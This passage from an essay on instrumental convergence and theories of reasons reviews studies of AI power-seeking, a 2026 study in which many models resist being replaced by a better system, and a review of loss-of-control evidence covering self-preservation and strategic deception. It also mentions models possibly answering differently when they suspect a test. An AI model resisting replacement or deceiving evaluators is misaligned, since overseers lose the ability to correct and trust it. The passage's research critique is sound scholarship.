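The rate rose at first, then fell to less than half of where it began. The fall from the first stage to the last was unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values between 0.009 and 0.03 depending on the test. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested only its first and last stages.

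These results count against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always makes such behaviour more common. They are weaker evidence about instrumental convergence itself because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a model has little to gain from acquiring resources or surviving when its reward depends only on getting a maths problem right. Bostrom could accept the results, since he was writing about agents whose goals extend beyond a single question.

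It is also unclear what the scores measure. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks whether it would consider subtle ways of dealing with them. A model that suggests some may only be answering the question. The researchers checked whether harmful wording in the prompts explained the trend and found that it probably didn't. But wording that stays the same throughout training could explain many individual answers, even if it doesn't explain why the rate changed.

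The judging was also uncertain, since a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 69% of the answers, and on only 55% at step 200, where the rate was highest. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit may have cut off some of their answers before they reached a plan, which would make the final rate look too low.

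#### Whether a model favours itself

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested models for inconsistency instead of asking them whether they wanted to survive. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as its possible replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

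Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often mentioned the cost and risk of switching when they were the existing system, but dismissed the same concerns when they were the replacement.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, the replacement usually agreed with the outsider, but the existing system often didn't. This suggests that the inconsistency came mostly from existing systems resisting replacement rather than from replacements promoting themselves.

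But a model could behave like this without caring whether it survived. A barrister who argues for the buyer on Monday and the seller on Tuesday also contradicts herself, because her role requires it. The models may likewise have been playing their parts. The test can't rule this out, because a model playing its part would favour itself in both roles, just as one that wanted to survive for the sake of some further goal would. Migliarini and colleagues accept that the test doesn't reveal the models' underlying motives.

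Their other results are mixed. The table below shows how often two versions of the model Qwen3-30B favoured themselves when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt. The "thinking" version reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a modified version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
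| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The system should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

An agent that wanted to survive only for the sake of its goal should mind being replaced less if its successor would probably pursue the same goal. Both versions resisted less when the new system was a modified version of the old one, which fits this explanation. But a modified version might also seem easier to install. The thinking version's rate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points when nothing was added, so some differences in the last column may be due to chance.

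Reasoning for longer usually reduced the bias. For example, the smaller Qwen3-8B favoured itself in 85.6% of scenarios without extended reasoning and 41.6% with it. If the models resisted replacement because they had worked out that survival was useful, we might expect more reasoning to increase the bias. The fall is easier to explain if the bias comes from playing a role and the model notices the inconsistency when it thinks for longer. Alternatively, the model may realise it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the researchers want.

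A low rate doesn't show that a model is reasoning well either. In a separate test with the real names and scores of existing models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed at least half the time to be replaced by nearly every alternative, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, although Claude had the higher scores.

#### The wider evidence

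*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead people to lose control of AI systems. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. They gave the same verdict on self-preservation and on strategic deception, which had the most evidence. The evidence pointed slightly against situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of what it is. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

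Uuk and colleagues considered only systems available up to the middle of 2025, so their conclusion may not apply to later, more capable systems. They also note that striking results attract more attention, which probably made the studies they chose look more alarming than the evidence as a whole. They think a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to run responsibly.

The review doesn't show whether any of the models reasoned from goals to means. The reviewers address part of the problem when they ask whether a study measures the right property, since a model that repeats a familiar story about deception may not be deceiving anyone. For strategic deception, they thought it was still unclear whether models were pursuing goals or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

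### Could an experiment favour one theory of reasons?

Suppose an experiment showed beyond doubt that a machine worked out that it needed more processors to compute pi, and took them from a hospital for that purpose. The theories would still disagree about whether it had a reason to take them, just as they disagree about whether it has a reason to buy them. The experiment wouldn't count against any of the theories, because none of them predicted that the machine would leave the processors alone.

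A refusal by the machine would not settle whether goals give reasons either. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. Both sides would expect a sensible agent to refuse, but Schroeder could still say that there was an outweighed reason to cause the tumours, and Kiesewetter and Gertken could still say that there was none.

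Experiments can help show which theories apply to a machine. Researchers could give a machine one task that it judges worthwhile and another that it judges pointless, and see whether it works equally hard to find the means to each. If it did, its judgements about what is worthwhile would seem to have little influence on what it pursues. Raz's account of why people take the means to their goals would then not fit the machine, though he could still be right about reasons.

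On the view that Kolodny and Brunero share, an experiment could also show that a reason is weaker than it seemed. It might show, for example, that the machine usually loses interest in processors after buying them. But an experiment couldn't show that reasons depend on probabilities in this way.

Researchers could also test whether a machine forms intentions. They could let it settle on one of two equally good suppliers and then make the other slightly cheaper, before it has spent anything. A machine that recalculates its best action at every moment would switch. If the machine being tested kept to its choice without reconsidering, and planned its deliveries around that supplier, this would be some evidence that it had an intention in Bratman's sense. Philosophers would still disagree about whether that intention gave it a reason to pay the higher price.
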